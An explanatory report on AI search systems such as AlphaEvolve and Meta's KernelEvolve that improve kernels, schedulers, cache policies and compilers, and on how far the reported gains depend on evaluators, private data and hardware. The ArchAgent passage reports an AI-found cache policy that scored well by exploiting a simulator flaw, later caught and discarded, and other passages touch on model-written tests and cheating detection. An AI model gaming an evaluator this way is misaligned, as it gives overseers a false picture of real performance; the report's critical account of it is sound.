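# AI systems that improve their developers' own infrastructure, and what their gains depend on

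## What are these systems, and what do they need besides a model?

Companies that develop AI run their models on enormous amounts of hardware, and several now report that their own AI systems improve the software that runs on it. Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, the best documented of these systems, in May 2025, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported results. The improvements are mostly small and technical, such as a faster matrix multiplication, a data centre with fewer idle processors, or a training script that runs in a fraction of the time. Each improvement used a language model, but also many other resources, most of which belong to the company, such as its code, its records of real use and its chips. Almost anyone can rent a strong language model, so whether a university or a smaller firm can expect similar gains depends largely on these other resources.

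### Code that never stops running

An accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of machine learning, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). The most common kind is the GPU, sold by NVIDIA and AMD. Google (TPU), Meta (MTIA) and Amazon (Trainium) design their own accelerators.

A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavy operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Meta (2026) describes kernels as the layer that turns a model's high-level operations into instructions for a specific chip. The main difficulty in matrix multiplication is memory. The chip has a little fast memory and a lot of slow memory, so the kernel cuts the matrices into tiles and loads a few at a time. Tiles that are too big overflow the fast memory, tiles that are too small leave the chip waiting for data, and the best size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices.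 In their survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) write that kernels dominate the running time of large language models, and that kernel quality often affects overall speed and cost more than the chip's peak performance does. They add that a kernel written for one chip and workload rarely suits another, so engineers keep having to start over. Meta's KernelEvolve team (2025) estimates in *KernelEvolve* that each new version takes an expert two to eight weeks.

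A cluster scheduler, such as Google's Borg, is software that decides which machine in a data centre runs each job. Suppose a machine has 100 gigabytes of memory and 50 processor cores, and the scheduler fills all the memory with jobs that need only 30 cores. The other 20 cores sit idle, because no further job can run without memory. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) call such idle capacity stranded resources. A scheduler that matches jobs to machines a little better strands fewer of them.

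Novikov and colleagues say any improvement to kernels and schedulers is valuable because these programs run all day, for years. Saving one per cent on a program run only once is pointless. A one per cent saving gives a company with 100,000 busy accelerators the equivalent of about 1,000 more, but gives a laboratory with 50 the equivalent of half of one.

The saving also depends on how much of the total running time the improved code takes up. If a kernel accounts for a fraction *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the total time falls by a fraction *p*(1 − 1/*s*). So a kernel that takes 10% of the time and becomes 1.25 times as fast saves 2% overall, and a company could accurately report either the 1.25-fold speedup or the 2% saving. The KernelEvolve team, which has an interest in the result, estimates that even marginal kernel gains cut running costs by millions of dollars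 at Meta's scale.

### The search loop

An evaluator is code that automatically runs a candidate program and returns a score. In a search loop, a language model proposes changes to a program, the evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next proposals.

Suppose the task is to sort lists of numbers faster. A programmer supplies a working sorting function (the seed program) and an evaluator that runs each candidate on 1,000 lists of random numbers, rejects it if it sorts any list incorrectly, and otherwise returns its running time. The seed takes 90 seconds. In round one, the language model receives the seed and its score and proposes three rewrites. The first cuts each list in half, sorts the halves and merges them, which takes 4 seconds. The second only tidies the original and takes 80 seconds. The third takes 1 second, but the evaluator rejects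 it because it drops repeated numbers. In round two, the model receives the two accepted programs and combines them, using the merging method on long lists and the tidied original on short pieces, which takes 3 seconds. In round three, it adjusts what counts as "short" and reduces the time to 2.7 seconds. It also proposes a version that first looks for stretches already in order, but that version takes 2.9 seconds because the search adds time and random lists contain few such stretches. The loop then stops and returns the 2.7-second program.

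Real systems follow the same steps with more components. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program and a few others from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores. It then applies the edit the model returns and runs the evaluator. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked correct programs go back into the database. The database also preserves some variety, because a search that keeps only the current best program can get stuck on one idea. The 80-second sort, for example, looked unpromising after round one, but round two needed it. Meta's loop gives the model a diagnosis as well as a running time, for instance that a kernel is waiting on memory and has spare arithmetic capacity.

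### Five ingredients

The sorting example depends on five things, as does every similar gain the companies report: the model, the search loop, the evaluator, the internal code and production data, and the accelerators together with the scale at which the company uses the result.

The model proposes the changes, and better models help. Novikov and colleagues got worse results from AlphaEvolve when they replaced its mixture of a fast and a strong Gemini model with a single small one. Results were also worse when they kept the models but removed the evolution, so that every prompt contained the same starting program, and when they removed the background information from the prompt. These comparisons used mathematical problems, so they don't show how much the model contributed to a faster kernel or a fuller data centre.

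Of the five, the search loop is probably the easiest to obtain outside the companies. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source versions that appeared after AlphaEvolve, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another. Google also offers AlphaEvolve itself to its cloud customers. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, customers must supply working code and the metrics for judging improvements to it. A plain-language description of the problem is not enough. The service therefore provides the model and the loop, and the customer must supply the other three.

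Writing the evaluator can be most of the work. Without its check for missing numbers, the sorting loop would have selected a broken program in round one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes subject experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints that their first statement of the goal had left out. Some goals can't be tested automatically, and Novikov and colleagues place tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

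Internal code supplies the seed, and production data (records of real use, such as job histories or the shapes of the matrices that users multiply) determine what the evaluator should test. The seed is the baseline for measuring any speedup. AlphaEvolve accepts seeds so crude that they only return a constant, and a huge gain over a program like that may be worth nothing, whereas a gain of a few per cent over code that experts have tuned for years can be worth a lot. The program that looked for stretches already in order lost in the earlier example, but if the company's real lists arrive almost sorted, as records by date often do, it was the best program, and only somebody with the real lists could have known. Internal resources also include private documents, such as the manuals for Meta's own MTIA chips, which Meta gives its system because no public model has trained on code for them.

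These systems need accelerators at two stages. The first is scoring candidates, at least when the target is a kernel, because a kernel's speed on one chip is a poor guide to its speed on another. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating each candidate, and say that thousands of proposals are enough for a search. A thousand candidates at the full rate would take 100,000 compute-hours, but in practice the system first runs each one on small tests that use little compute and drops the weak ones early. The second stage is deployment, when the company needs a fleet of accelerators to run the winning candidate and realize the savings.

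### Rerun, transfer, check

Saying that outsiders "reproduced" one of these gains could mean any of three things: they reran it, getting the same result on the same target; they transferred it, getting a comparable gain on their own system; or they checked it, independently confirming the company's claim by any method.

In an invented case, a company announces that its search loop found a sorting function 10% faster than its old one, and that installing it everywhere cut the processor time its data centres use by 0.5%. It publishes both functions and the test lists but keeps its usage records private. A student times the published functions on the same type of processor and also gets 10%, so the rerun succeeds. An insurance firm then runs an open-source loop on its own sorting code and finds no improvement because that code was already close to optimal, so the transfer fails. No one outside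 the company can check the 0.5%, the figure that reflects money saved, because the usage records are private. An auditor with access to them could check it in an afternoon without running any search.

A method can also transfer successfully when the original result can't be rerun. If the company had published nothing and the insurance firm had found 12% in its own code, that would be good evidence that the method works, but rather weak evidence about the company's 0.5%.

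Rerunning published work now takes much less work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a public benchmark, CORE-Bench, in which an AI system receives a paper's code and data and must reproduce the published results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored nearly perfectly fifteen months later. If that holds outside the benchmark, the remaining obstacle to rerunning a company's result is mostly access to its code and data.

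### Three kinds of company claim

Companies support the general statement that AI speeds up their work with three different sorts of number, often on the same page.

A gain measured in a live system is the most direct evidence of improvement. Google reports that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources in its whole fleet, measured after the rule went into service. The figure therefore accounts for any practical problems that reduced the gain. But it applies only to that fleet and its mix of jobs, and only Google can measure it.

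A score on an internal test task is some evidence of a model's skill. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But the starting code was evidently very inefficient, and Anthropic's production code probably has much less room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its large models 52 times faster, or even 2 times faster.

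Some developers also report how much of the work AI does. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Such figures depend heavily on what is counted. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in autumn 2025 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the share at that time nearer 50% for merged code, and closer to 90% if scripts that were run once and thrown away were included. It also points out that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a speedup. A useful change can be a tiny share of the code. For example, the scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's fleet is only seven lines long.

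Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tried to work out what the figure implies for researchers' total output. If researchers used to spend a fraction β of their time on code, their code output rises by a factor *M*, and everything else they do stays the same, then in the simplest standard economic model their total output rises by a factor of *M* to the power β. With β at one half and *M* at 8, the factor is √8, or about 2.8.

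Changing how easily code and other work are assumed to substitute for each other barely affects the estimate, but the estimate falls if the new code is padded. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote more lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. Allowing for that, and for AI helping more with low-stakes code than with important code, Kwa gets between 1.8 and 2.1. A laboratory's pace depends on computing power as well as people, and one published rule of thumb for combining the two reduces even the 2.8 that makes no allowance for padding to about 1.8. Eight times as much code may therefore mean less than twice as much progress. These are Kwa's own assumptions, and others at METR disagree with them. He thinks Anthropic's internal data could settle at least part of the question.

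## What did AlphaEvolve improve inside Google, and what did each gain rest on?

In the white paper that introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, Novikov and colleagues describe four uses inside Google: a rule for placing jobs on machines, the tiling of a kernel used to train Gemini (Google's family of language models), an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, and an attention kernel that runs on GPUs. All four used the same loop, but the evaluators differed a lot, and so did the evidence that each gain lowered Google's computing bill.

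### The loop in detail

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a program with special comments marking the blocks that the system may change. Everything else stays fixed, including a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores, so the model can't raise a score by rewriting the test. Higher scores always count as better, so a task that aims for a short running time has to return the time as a negative number.

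Novikov and colleagues illustrate one round of the loop with a program that trains an image classifier. The marked blocks hold the neural network's design and training settings. AlphaEvolve takes two versions from its database, the current one with an accuracy of 86.2% and an earlier one with 79.6%. It puts both into a prompt with their scores, an instruction to act as an expert software developer, and rules for writing changes. The model outputs a note that the network is too small and several proposed edits, one of which replaces the network's three blocks of layers with six. Each edit contains the exact old text and its replacement, so the model can change a few lines of a long file without writing out the rest.

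AlphaEvolve varies its prompts from round to round, because a model that keeps getting the same request tends to give similar answers. A user can write several versions of the same instruction for AlphaEvolve to pick from at random, and can add equations, code or whole papers as background. The model can also write instructions for later prompts, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database, much as it evolves the programs.

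In the white paper, AlphaEvolve uses two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and produces many proposals, while Gemini 2.0 Pro is slower but more capable and occasionally produces a better one. To drop weak candidates early, AlphaEvolve can test programs in stages of increasing difficulty, and a program has to do well enough in each stage to reach the next. For qualities that are hard to compute, such as simplicity, it can use a language model to grade the program and add that grade to the scores. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often helped even when they cared about only one. They guess that programs that do well on different measures are built differently, which gives the model more varied examples.

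Novikov and colleagues keep the database varied by combining ideas from two older methods. In MAP-Elites, the database sorts programs into cells by some trait, such as length, and keeps the best one in each cell, so a short program competes only with other short ones. In an island model, several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Useful changes often build on one another over many rounds. For example, the winning program in a search for faster ways to multiply matrices came from 15 successive changes.

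FunSearch, a similar system that Google DeepMind built in 2023, had limits that would have ruled out most of the infrastructure work. It changed a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines to improve a single score. It needed millions of proposals, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. If each test took an hour on an accelerator, a search of that size would take millions of accelerator-hours. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of proposals, and can test each one for hours on many accelerators at once. FunSearch gave its model only earlier solutions and did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve also gives its models background material, and its results improve with better models.

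### Placing jobs in data centres

Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, first finds the machines that are available and able to run a job, then ranks them. AlphaEvolve worked on a function that contributes to the ranking by scoring each machine based on the job's processor and memory needs and the machine's free processors and memory. Because Borg ranks only machines that can run the job, a poor function could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it.

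Novikov and colleagues started the search from the function Google already had in production. They evaluated candidates with a simulator that replayed historical snapshots of the jobs and machines in Google's data-centre fleet. They then tested the winning function on recent snapshots that the search had never used, and Google installed it across the fleet once it had beaten the production function there too. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results and gave the 0.7% figure for recovered capacity.

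The published function is short enough to work through by hand. Let *c* be the job's processor need divided by the machine's free processors, and *m* the job's memory need divided by the machine's free memory. Then

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the machine with the highest score, meaning the one closest to zero, ranks first. Suppose a job needs 4 processors (CPUs) and 16 GB of memory, and Borg has four candidate machines.

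| Free on the machine | *c* | *m* | *c* + *m* | *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* | Score | Free after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 CPUs, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | −2.2 | 36 CPUs, 144 GB |
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −3.0 | 4 CPUs, 16 GB |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −4.0 | nothing |
| 32 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 4.25 | −4.875 | 28 CPUs, 16 GB |

The two ratios, *m*/*c* and *c*/*m*, measure how poorly the job's mix of processors and memory matches what the machine has free. This job needs 4 GB for each processor. The machine in the last row has only 1 GB free for each, so *m*/*c* is 4 and the score is the worst of the four. If Borg put the job there anyway, a second job of the same kind would use up the remaining memory and strand 24 processors. The sum of the two ratios is at least 2, and equals 2 only when *c* and *m* are the same.

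The other part, *c* + *m*, is low when the job would use a small share of the machine's free capacity. Among machines that fit the job's shape equally well, the function therefore ranks the emptiest first. The machine that the job would fill exactly comes third, even though using it would strand nothing. Many packing rules instead fill nearly full machines first, to keep the empty ones for large jobs.

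A machine with a large enough mismatch always scores lower than a machine of the right shape, however full the second machine is. When *c* equals *m*, the score can't fall below −4, because neither can be more than 1. When one is more than about 3.7 times the other, the two ratios alone add up to more than 4, which puts the score below −4.

Novikov and colleagues don't explain why this combination suits Google's jobs. The search kept it because it did well in the simulator. Nothing in the formula is secret or specific to Google. It has no constants to tune, and it treats processors and memory alike. The evidence that it works is private and comes from the simulator, the snapshots and the live fleet. Another function might do better at a company whose jobs are mostly small, or whose machines all have the same shape. Borg also weighs other objectives when it chooses a machine, so even at Google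 it doesn't always pick the one with the highest score.

The 0.7% is a gain over Google's previous function. Some of it might have been available without AlphaEvolve, because Google also had a competing approach, a neural network trained by trial and error (deep reinforcement learning). Novikov and colleagues say the AlphaEvolve function performed better and was easier to understand, debug and install, but they don't say how much better it performed.

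The model was probably the weakest part of the set-up. Novikov and colleagues said in May 2025 that the function had been in production for more than a year. Google released Gemini 2.0 only in December 2024, so the search, which used an early version of AlphaEvolve, must have run on older models. The white paper's acknowledgements list eighteen people who led, contributed to, advised on or reviewed the scheduling work. The result was seven lines of code, but people had to build and maintain the simulator, turn the scheduling problem into a function that a search could improve, and take responsibility for changing the scheduler on every machine Google has.

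### Tiling a kernel that trains Gemini

The second target was the choice of tile size in a matrix multiplication kernel. Engineers used to either run an automatic search over tile sizes or write a rule that picks a tile size for any matrix shape. The search interrupts their work and has to be rerun whenever the shape changes. A good rule is hard to write because it has to account for the chip, the memory that neighbouring operations need, and details of the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chip.

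AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule to choose tile sizes. Novikov and colleagues automatically collected the shapes that people at Google actually use with the kernel. They scored candidates on half of the shapes by timing the kernel on real TPUs, and used the other half to test whether the winning rule worked on shapes outside the search. Correctness again followed from what the search could edit, because a rule that chooses tile sizes can make the kernel slow but can't change its answer.

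The winning rule, which Google put into production, made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule Google's experts had designed, and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The two figures are compatible if the kernel accounted for roughly 5% of training time, since *p*(1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01 gives a share *p* of about 0.053. If "23% faster" means that the running time fell by 23%, the share is about 4.3%. Either way, at least 94% of training time was spent outside the code that AlphaEvolve was improving.

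Novikov and colleagues call the 1% "corresponding" to the kernel speedup, so it's unclear whether they measured it on whole training runs or calculated it from the kernel's share. They also don't say whether the 23% is an average over all the shapes or only the held-out half. They report that the work took days of automated experiments, where it used to take engineers several months. In the announcement, they say it used to take weeks. The days presumably cover the search but not building the evaluator.

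The white paper doesn't give the number of TPUs used in this search, but *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, from a group mostly at Google, gives the number for a comparable one. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, but requires at least a hundred times as much computation. The group used AlphaEvolve to speed up several of the kernels involved, testing candidates in parallel on 100 v5e TPUs. The results came within 24 hours, so each search took at most 2,400 chip-hours.

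That search could edit the kernels themselves, so a candidate could be wrong as well as slow. For one of the two encryption schemes, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the output and compared it with the known answer. For the other, it used a hidden set of fixed inputs and outputs. A programmer also reviewed the best program before merging it, because there is no automatic way to prove that the new code always does the same as the old. The score was the time the whole operation took on a real chip, since speeding up one piece of a calculation may only make it wait longer for data from the others. The model received each candidate's result along with measurements of how well the candidate used the chip's memory and arithmetic units.

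The largest gain was 2.5-fold, on a step called bootstrapping, and it came from three changes. The old code reloaded the same parameters on every pass through a loop, and handling eight passes together let it reuse them. Splitting one large block of data in two let the chip load the second half while still calculating with the first. The third change removed a conversion to an 8-bit format, which was unnecessary because the numbers ran only from 0 to 255 and their existing format could represent all of them. Removing it cut the time from 6.29 to 3.35 milliseconds. Two operations from the other scheme gained only 1.31-fold and 1.18-fold. The starting code was public and its designers had already tuned it for TPUs, but a training kernel for Gemini has probably had far more attention from experts, which may be why 23% was a good result there.

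### Removing bits from a TPU circuit

Engineers use a language such as Verilog to describe what a chip's circuits do with each signal, and programs called synthesis tools turn the description into a network of logic gates. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit and asked it to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it computes. Engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily.

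AlphaEvolve found a simple circuit rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. For example, the sum of two 8-bit numbers never needs more than 9 bits, so a circuit that sets aside 10 has an unnecessary wire. TPU designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct, and Google included it in a TPU then in development. The white paper doesn't describe how the evaluator scored area and power, but its acknowledgements list one colleague who provided the infrastructure to evaluate circuits and four others who verified the results.

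The synthesis tools independently found the same improvement later in the design process, so the finished chip would probably have lacked the unnecessary bits anyway. Novikov and colleagues present the result as a demonstration that AlphaEvolve can improve a design early and in the language chip engineers already use, and they give no figure for area or power saved. This is the weakest gain of the four results, but it is somewhat stronger as evidence of what the loop can do, because the designers accepted the change and errors in silicon are very expensive to fix.

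### An attention kernel on GPUs

Attention is the central operation of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. FlashAttention is the most common way of computing it on an accelerator. At Google, a compiler called XLA translates the attention code into a series of intermediate versions, each closer to what the chip will run. These versions exist to help with debugging, and people normally don't edit them. The compiler has also already optimized them.

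Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve directly edit this compiler output for the attention kernel and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, as configured for one heavily used model that Google runs on GPUs. The evaluator measured each candidate's running time and compared its results with those of the original code on random inputs. Because random inputs can miss an error that appears only in unusual cases, human experts then checked that the final version was correct for every possible input. The white paper doesn't give the time they needed.

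The kernel became 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. In the announcement, Novikov and colleagues put the kernel figure at "up to" 32.5%. They don't report what share of the model's running time the kernel takes, so the overall saving can't be calculated. If the share were 30%, a 1.32-fold speedup would save about 7% of the running time, and if it were 5%, about 1%. In the white paper, they report that Google put the Borg function and the tiling rule into service, but they don't report this for the new code. They write that such improvements could later be built into compilers.

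The FlashAttention gain depended least on things only Google has. GPUs are for sale, FlashAttention is a published method, and anyone with the same chip and code could measure the running time used as the score. However, Google doesn't name the model or publish the edited code. For Borg, Google published the winning code, but outsiders can't repeat the test that selected it.

### What Google added in 2026

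In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had gone from pilot tests to being a core part of Google's infrastructure. Outside customers had already had access to a private preview for some months, and the service became generally available in July, according to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), a post that Google later updated. The May report briefly describes four new internal results but doesn't name the evaluators or the starting code. For two of the results, research papers by Google staff and academic co-authors very probably contain these details.

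The first of those concerns processor caches. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data the processor is likely to need again, and a replacement policy decides which data to discard when the cache is full. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve helped find better policies in two days, which used to take months of intensive human work. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) make the same claim in nearly the same words in *ArchAgent*, and the May report thanks both Gupta and Jain.

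Gupta and colleagues used a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro as the models and tested their candidates on ChampSim, a public processor simulator. Google has published the eleven recordings of its data-centre programs that served as workloads. A full simulation can take two to four days, so the search used simulations of only 20 million instructions, and the final test used 75 million. The search started from Mockingjay, the best published policy on an older and more widely used set of test programs. On Google's programs, Mockingjay did 9.5% worse than discarding the least recently used data. AlphaEvolve removed most of Mockingjay and arrived at something close to an older policy, SHiP, with a faster way of learning which data to keep.

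The programs ran 8.2% faster with the winning policy than with the simple one, against 2.9% faster with SHiP, the best earlier policy on these programs. The paper reports the difference as a 5.3% improvement, which applies to processors that also fetch data in advance. Without that feature, the lead over SHiP was about 3 points. The search and the final test used the same eleven programs, though the final test ran them for longer, so the result doesn't show how the policy would do on other programs. The result also comes from simulation. Neither publication reports a chip that uses the policy, and a person still had to check that hardware engineers could build it.

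In an early run, AlphaEvolve produced a policy that seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4% on the older test programs, but it was exploiting a flaw in the simulator, ChampSim. The flaw made some data disappear when the processor should have written it to memory, which saved a lot of time. Gupta and colleagues noticed the problem and discarded the policy. After 18 days of searching, the valid gain over Mockingjay on those programs was 0.9%. The "two days" in the May report therefore covers only the most successful search, not the other searches, the work on the simulator or the manual checks. *ArchAgent v2* (2026), a follow-up, puts the time for finding the policies at "within a month".

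Another system, *Agentic Architect* (2026), also started from Mockingjay and evolved a policy that beat it by about half a per cent on average. On Google's recordings, which the search hadn't used, both policies did much worse, and the evolved one beat Mockingjay by only about 1.2%. That supports the view that the 5.3% depended on searching with Google's own workloads. These workloads are public, which is unusual for production data.

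The May report also credits AlphaEvolve with compiler insights that cut the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. The source is probably *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which describes using AlphaEvolve to rewrite the inlining rule in LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler. Inlining copies the body of a function into the place that calls it. This often makes a program longer, but if only one place calls the function, the compiler can then delete the original, and the program gets shorter. The rule decides whether to inline each call. The compiler separately checks that each inlining is legal, so a bad rule can produce a large program but not an incorrect one.

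Chen and colleagues scored each inlining rule by the compiled size of an internal Google search application. Starting from a rule that never inlines anything, AlphaEvolve took a day and a half to find one that made the application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's standard rule did. They then had the model write rules with adjustable numbers, while a conventional optimization program tried ten settings of those numbers in each round. This method reached a reduction of more than 5% in about five hours, and the share of unusable candidates fell from over 65% to 13%. The resulting rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for the standard one, which also has to serve other purposes.

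On more than ten other programs that Google uses in production, the new rule made files 8.79% smaller on average than the standard rule did. This is presumably the "nearly 9%". But Google already had a neural network, trained about two years earlier, that achieved 8.52%. A program that takes up 100 MB with the standard rule would take up 91.48 MB with the network and 91.21 MB with AlphaEvolve's rule, so the new rule saves about 0.3% if Google was already using the network for that program. The new rule may still be worth having, because engineers can read it and don't need to include a neural network in the compiler. Its results were also consistent across four monthly versions of the search application, which it made between 5.75% and 5.95% smaller.

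In the same paper's attempt to make programs faster instead of smaller, the gain depended on both the model and the seed. Starting from the rule that never inlines, a search with Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving at 2.4% slower than the standard rule. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, starting from the same rule, did not beat the standard rule in about a week. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the best rule that Gemini 2.5 Pro had found, it reached a gain of 0.61%. On another compiler problem, deciding which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage, the search ended 0.15% behind the existing rule, which Chen and colleagues count as a match.

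The May report is the main evidence for the result on Spanner, Google's distributed database. Databases of this kind first save new data in small files and later merge them into larger ones, a process called compaction. Each merge writes old data to disk again, so the database writes more than its users asked it to store. The ratio between the two amounts is called write amplification. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve improved the rules for compaction and reduced this ratio by 20%. A database can also lower the ratio by merging less often, but then it has to search more files to answer a query, and outdated data stays on disk longer. Novikov and colleagues don't report the effect on reading speed or disk space, or whether the 20% comes from a simulation or from live databases.

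Google also uses AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, says in the same report that it proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. This may or may not be the circuit from 2025. That change simply removed spare bits, and other tools found it too, so it doesn't sound counterintuitive. The dates don't settle it. In Network World's *Q&A*, Google's Mark Lohmeyer says that a new generation of hardware arrives roughly every year and that design starts two years or more in advance, so a chip that was "upcoming" in May 2025 could be the "next generation" of May 2026 or an earlier one. Google hasn't published how much area or power the new circuit saves, or said whether its synthesis tools would have found it too.

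## How does Meta's agent write code for chips that only Meta has?

Language models learn to program the GPUs and TPUs in the previous section from years of public manuals, tutorials and example code. Meta has published papers on the design of its own chip, MTIA, but a model's training data contain hardly any of the manuals or code needed to program it. KernelEvolve, Meta's system for writing and speeding up kernels, gives the model the missing documents during the search.

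### What a model gets wrong about MTIA

KernelEvolve writes most of its kernels in Triton, a Python-like language first developed for GPUs. Meta has its own version of Triton for MTIA, with extra commands that match the chip. The MTIA 2i generation is a grid of 64 processing elements, each with two small processor cores and separate circuits for work such as matrix multiplication. When a whole row of elements needs the same numbers, one element can read them from slow memory and pass them to its neighbours, so in a row of eight, one read could replace eight. But all the elements involved must go through the same sequence of loads, a rule that someone who had seen only GPU code would be unlikely to guess. An element that doesn't need some of the data must still read and discard it, using a special command in Meta's Triton.

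The KernelEvolve team reports that models that aren't given the MTIA documents write GPU-style code, which fails to compile or gives wrong answers on MTIA. The team gives no failure rate.

A missing kernel can be worse for Meta than a slow one. Its advertising models use over 200 operations to prepare raw data, such as converting page IDs into row numbers. If MTIA has no kernel for one of these operations, Meta has to run part of the model on other machines. In one production model, preparing the data on a separate group of CPU servers raised the response time of the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds, and Meta needs to serve ads in under 100.

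### From a request to a finished kernel

An engineer names an operation, a chip and a performance goal. KernelEvolve then looks up relevant documents, has the model write a candidate, tests it on the chip, and uses the results to decide what to look up and change next.

The document store holds at least 100 documents, 15 to 40 for each of three chip families (NVIDIA, AMD and MTIA). One folder contains rules for valid kernels, including a ban on calling a ready-made library instead of writing the kernel. Another contains general advice on tuning and debugging, and a third describes the hardware. A separate model process reads an index and fetches only a few files for the model, and its choice depends on the last result. For example, if the compiler rejects an MTIA command, the process fetches the pages on Meta's extensions to Triton. If a document links to Meta's internal code, KernelEvolve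 also fetches that code, from a repository of billions of lines, so the model gets working examples by Meta's engineers as well as manuals. Meta says the system also writes successful strategies back into the store for later searches.

KernelEvolve searches a tree in which each node is one version of the kernel and its children are attempts to improve it. In the runs that the KernelEvolve team plots for simple operations, the first ten versions are independent drafts, and the next forty build on earlier versions and their test results. A version's score is the running time of the machine learning library PyTorch divided by the running time of the new kernel, or zero if the kernel is wrong. KernelEvolve can always continue from the best version, or it can use Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly returns to promising branches but sometimes tries neglected ones. It can show the model the results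 of a version's parent or siblings, or it can withhold the history, which helps when the search is stuck on one idea. If Meta has already optimized a similar operation, the search can start from that kernel.

A job harness, the software that runs the evaluator on many machines, then compiles, tests and profiles each candidate. The candidate's file contains a simple PyTorch version of the operation, the new kernel and code that creates test inputs. A fixed program, not the language model, turns the file into test scripts. The scripts run both versions on the real chip, compare the outputs and measure the time. Meta calls the comparison bitwise, which means an exact match, but the paper describes a tolerance, about 0.05% for one kernel. The language model also seems to write the PyTorch version and the test inputs, so the tests may be too easy. *MKEvolve* (2026), another system for writing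 kernels, relies on programmed checks and cheating detection instead of tests from a model.

Much of the harness exists to save time. Compiling the tools for each test would take ten minutes or more, so Meta keeps prebuilt environments for each type of chip and rebuilds them regularly, which cuts the wait to seconds. One server may run hundreds of searches but have only 8 GPUs or 24 MTIA chips, so KernelEvolve sends the tests to a shared pool of hundreds of accelerators.

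The harness also records why a kernel is slow. On MTIA, a profiler shows how busy each processing element and special circuit was, and how often the chip waited for memory. The language model turns these measurements into a short report with a suggested fix, which determines the next documents to fetch. If a kernel crashes, the MTIA compiler can output the C++ code it generated from the Triton program. The model edits that code and reruns it within seconds, without recompiling everything.

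KernelEvolve can use outside models, such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5, or Meta's own, so its results don't depend on a private model. But using outside models means putting private hardware documents into prompts. The KernelEvolve team suggests training models on test results to adapt them to a chip without exposing hardware details, and Meta says it already trains smaller models on records of past searches. The team hasn't published what a finished kernel costs in model fees, and lists measuring this as future work.

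### What the speedups compare

The KernelEvolve team reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times over PyTorch. A one-dimensional convolution, which slides a small filter along a sequence of a user's actions, shows how much such figures depend on the chip. PyTorch's standard version launches five kernels, three of which only rearrange data in memory. Engineers often use a faster workaround that treats the sequence as a two-dimensional image and launches four. After 300 steps, KernelEvolve had a version with two kernels, which works on the data in its original layout. The speedups for the input size that Meta uses in production were:

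| Chip | Against the standard version | Against the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| MTIA v3 | 6.54 | 4.71 |

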